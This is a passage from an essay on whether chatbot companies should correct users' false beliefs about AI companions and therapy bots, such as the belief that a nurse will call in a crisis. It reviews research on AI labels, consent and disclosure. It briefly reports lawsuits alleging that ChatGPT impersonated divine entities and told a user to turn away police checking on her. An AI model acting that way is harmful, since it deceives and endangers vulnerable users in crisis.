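*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot can't provide care during a crisis. They can't infer this from the statement "I am an AI", because an AI could alert a nurse, just as Jane's chatbot alerts her therapist.

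The reminder would also have failed to address the problem in one of the lawsuits that Bélisle-Pipon discusses. Hannah Madden's complaint alleges that ChatGPT impersonated "divine entities" and advised her to turn away police officers who had come to check on her. Telling her that she wasn't talking to a human would not have contradicted the impersonation. She needed to hear that the entities were invented and that she should talk to the officers.

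*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a different notice. AI platforms would tell new users that conversations may come to involve emotional support, that this may reduce their preference for human connection over time, and that AI is no substitute for human connection. The rule would cover general-purpose assistants as well as companions, because many people start using an assistant for other things and only later come to confide in it. The notice would at least tell users something they may not know. It would also reach them before they had formed a bond with the AI, so it would not disturb an existing relationship.

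An opening notice is easy to forget, however. Someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet will probably click past a warning about loneliness, and she won't remember it six months later when she is typing about her marriage every night. According to a blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, short warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are unlikely to protect people from treating a chatbot as human, because the tendency runs so deep. Telling people that a chatbot has no feelings therefore probably won't do much. A clear sentence at the right moment has a better chance of correcting the belief that an employee will phone, because that is more like an ordinary factual mistake.

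### What people feel when they learn that AI wrote a reply

The most studied correction is a label identifying who wrote a message. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-generated reply. The researchers told some of them that a human had written it. These participants found the reply more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings. Those who suspected, without prompting, that the human had used AI felt less supported.

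The difference is modest. In one of the nine experiments, it was 0.34 standard deviations, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one told that the replies came from a human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025) repeated that experiment with a newer model and 272 people in a class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants again gave higher ratings to replies labelled as human, by 0.47 standard deviations, or less than one point on a ten-point scale. Both groups still rated the replies as very empathic.

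Zhao found that an AI label had only a small and uncertain effect on whether people felt understood, but more clearly reduced their sense that the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. Rubin and colleagues also found that most of the label's effect came from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. So a user who wants company probably has more to lose from learning the truth than one who wants help with an exercise on overgeneralization.

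But these experiments compare true labels with false ones, so they show what a person might lose if she thought a human was writing to her and learned otherwise. Denise already knows she is talking to an AI, so she has nothing more to lose from that label, and she recovered anyway. The fairer comparison is between people who got an AI reply and people who got a human reply, when both groups knew the source. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in Yin and colleagues' study felt equally heard in both cases. It also cites research in which talking about their emotions for 25 minutes benefited people whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human.

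Knowing that support comes from an AI can sometimes even help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for a job in a bookshop. Participants heard a recording of their supervisor being rude, wrote about how they felt, and then heard the same supportive message, which half believed came from a co-worker and half believed came from an AI. On a five-point scale, fear of being judged averaged 3.45 in the co-worker group and 3.00 in the AI group, and anxiety averaged 3.73 in the co-worker group and 3.19 in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 1,099 people, the AI also did better than a stranger from a support hotline.

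This seems to contradict Rubin and colleagues, who found that the AI label made people feel worse. The situation may partly explain the difference. Someone who has just been told off may worry more about what the listener thinks of her than about whether the listener cares. If so, the truth may reassure a user who is ashamed and hurt one who is lonely. Raveendhran and Foulk caution that they studied minor slights and measured people's reactions immediately afterwards. They also collected both experiments' data in 2021, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a long conversation.

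Labels can also create new mistakes. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated the same medical advice as less reliable and less empathic if they thought AI had written it. Their ratings were just as low if they thought a human and an AI had written it together. So a company that tells Denise about the AI may lead her to take a good exercise less seriously. It could prevent this by also telling her, truthfully, what evidence supports the exercise.

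*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that when people have a choice, they tend to choose empathy from humans, even though they rate AI's empathy higher. A clear correction might therefore have sent Maria to her therapist, but Ruth had no one to go to.

### A fuller explanation

In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Paul Christopher, Appelbaum, Lidz and colleagues tried to correct the therapeutic misconception itself. They asked 154 patients with conditions such as diabetes, cancer or depression to consider joining an imaginary trial for their own illness. First, 74 of the patients watched a 12-minute slideshow about how research differs from care. Then all the patients watched an ordinary consent presentation.

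The slideshow gave reasons as well as facts. It explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, and that they assign treatments at random so that nobody can steer certain patients into one group. It also explained why they fix the doses and why neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. It then said that all of this serves the science rather than the care of the people in the study.

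The slideshow group averaged 24.9 (the abstract gives 26.4) and the others 30.9 on a questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, where a higher score means more misconception. The six-point difference is like changing two or three of the ten answers from wrong to right, which is a real improvement but left plenty of misconception in place.

Researchers had feared that people who understood a trial would refuse to join it. In this study, 45 of the 80 patients in the ordinary group (56%) said they would take part, compared with 38 of the 74 in the slideshow group (51%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to be conclusive, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 10. More reassuringly, people who would join and people who wouldn't had almost identical misconception scores, 27.9 and 27.8. If the misconception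 made the trial attractive, those who wanted to join should have held it more strongly. However, the trial was imaginary, so patients could agree to join without committing themselves to anything.

A chatbot company could copy the method by telling Denise, "We give a warmer version to half our users, chosen at random, to see who stays." That would explain why her chatbot had changed.

The trial doesn't address Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern, though, because it didn't measure distress and the patients had no relationship with the imaginary researchers that the truth could spoil. Laestadius says the question is hard to study because researchers would need to observe people using chatbots in an emotional crisis, which an ethics committee might not approve. Chatbot companies already have the data, and she would like them to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the results,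 whatever they are.

### Would it be kinder to say nothing?

Suppose the research eventually shows that the truth upsets some users. A company might then argue:

1. The user is better off with the chatbot than without it.
2. If the company corrected her belief, she would end up worse off.
3. A provider may keep quiet about a fact if telling someone would leave her worse off.
4. So the company may leave her belief alone.

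The first premise is true of Ruth by stipulation, but the second is much harder to establish. Showing that the truth would upset her for an evening isn't enough, because she might then tell a friend how ill she is or join a shorter waiting list. Some of the comfort she would lose is also dangerous, such as the expectation that someone will ring.

The third premise resembles a doctor's privilege to withhold information that would seriously harm a patient. Courts have kept this privilege narrow. The UK Supreme Court considered it in 2015 in the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes whose baby had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during birth. Her obstetrician hadn't mentioned this risk because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left him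 with cerebral palsy. The court held that the doctor should have told Montgomery about the risk, and that the privilege doesn't allow a doctor to stop a patient from making a choice merely because the doctor thinks it is a bad one.

If the company fears that Denise would cancel her subscription and lose the benefit of the exercises, it can't appeal to therapeutic privilege, because that is the sort of choice the truth should allow her to make. A fear that Ruth would become suicidal is at least the right kind of reason. But unlike a doctor who withholds bad news, the company hasn't examined Ruth and has no duty to put her first. It also earns $15 a month from her, whereas a doctor normally has nothing to gain from a patient's ignorance.

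The privilege also covers only what the doctor does for the patient's good. A surgeon might be allowed to delay telling a patient a frightening prognosis, but he couldn't hide a plan to sell her tissue on the grounds that knowing would distress her. He could spare her the distress by not selling it. Similarly, if it would hurt Ruth to learn that the company trains new products on her conversations, the company can leave them out of the training.

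A placebo study suggests that patients may not have to be wrong about a treatment to benefit from it, though doctors long assumed that placebos worked only through deception. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues openly gave placebos to people with irritable bowel syndrome, telling them that the pills contained no active ingredient and that placebos had helped people with their condition. After three weeks, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got no pills. The study had only 80 patients, who reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may reflect a wish to please the researchers.

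A company that thinks its users need their illusions should therefore first try telling them the truth about what the chatbot doesn't provide and how much the exercises tend to help.

Patients can also decide in advance not to learn something. A woman whose mother had Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, may choose never to find out whether she carries the gene. Her doctor should respect this, because she knows what she is turning down and has her own reasons. Likewise, if Denise told her chatbot, "I know you're a program, so stop reminding me," the company could stop the reminders without deceiving her.

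But as with the terms she didn't read, she can't turn down information she doesn't know exists. The company should also ask her again if her situation changes. If a woman was mildly depressed when she switched off the reminders and later starts writing about suicide, she may need to hear that nobody will call.

### Waiting, rewording and leaving out

Someone who says that correcting the belief can do harm could be arguing that the company may delay the correction, that it should correct the belief in another way, or that it needn't correct it at all. These conclusions require different premises.

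Correction may wait if telling the user now would be worse for her than telling her later, the delay has an end, and in the meantime nobody takes advantage of her mistake and it doesn't put her in danger. Suppose Ruth writes at two in the morning that she can't stop crying. A notice about training on her conversations can wait until she is calmer, provided the company doesn't train on that night's conversation before she has answered. But if she writes that she is waiting for the nurse, the chatbot must tell her at once that no nurse is coming and help her reach someone who can come. Joshua Enneking's family alleges that he was waiting for help in a similar way.

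This argument doesn't depend on the chatbot benefiting Ruth. Interrupting her with a notice about data would be just as cruel if the exercises had never helped her.

To justify changing a reminder's wording or timing, the company needs to show only that the change would hurt users less and still leave them knowing the same fact. This is the easiest conclusion to defend, and most of what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say supports it. They suggest that a reminder may do less harm in a less emotional conversation, and they want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. A user loses nothing she was entitled to if she learns the truth when she is calm instead of during a panic attack.

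A gentler notice must still correct the belief, however. Suppose a company tests two notices about what happens in a crisis, then asks users whether anyone would ring them during one. After the blunt notice 90% correctly say no, but only 60% do after the gentle one. The gentle notice has spared some people distress by leaving many more users misinformed, so the two notices differ in more than tone.

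The company may leave out a correction if the belief doesn't affect anything that needs the user's permission, doesn't endanger her, and isn't something the company led her to believe. For example, a man may know that his companion chatbot is a program but be unable to shake the feeling that it is fond of him. If he sees his friends as often as before, would pay the same price without the feeling, and understands what happens to his messages, the company needn't keep telling him that the chatbot isn't fond of him. The company may also leave out reminders that a user has knowingly declined. Neither case depends on the claim that the user benefits from being wrong.

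A company would need a much stronger justification to stay silent for the user's own good. It would have to show that the truth would seriously harm this particular person, that no other wording or timing would avoid the harm, and that leaving her mistaken wouldn't expose her to something worse. Someone with no stake in her subscription should make that judgment. The company would also have to give up anything it could do only because she was mistaken, such as training on her conversations or charging her for safeguards that don't exist.

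Even then, the chatbot couldn't leave Ruth believing that someone would ring her. If she can't rely on anyone at the company, it could tell her so and ask whether there is a cousin or neighbour it may alert on a bad night.
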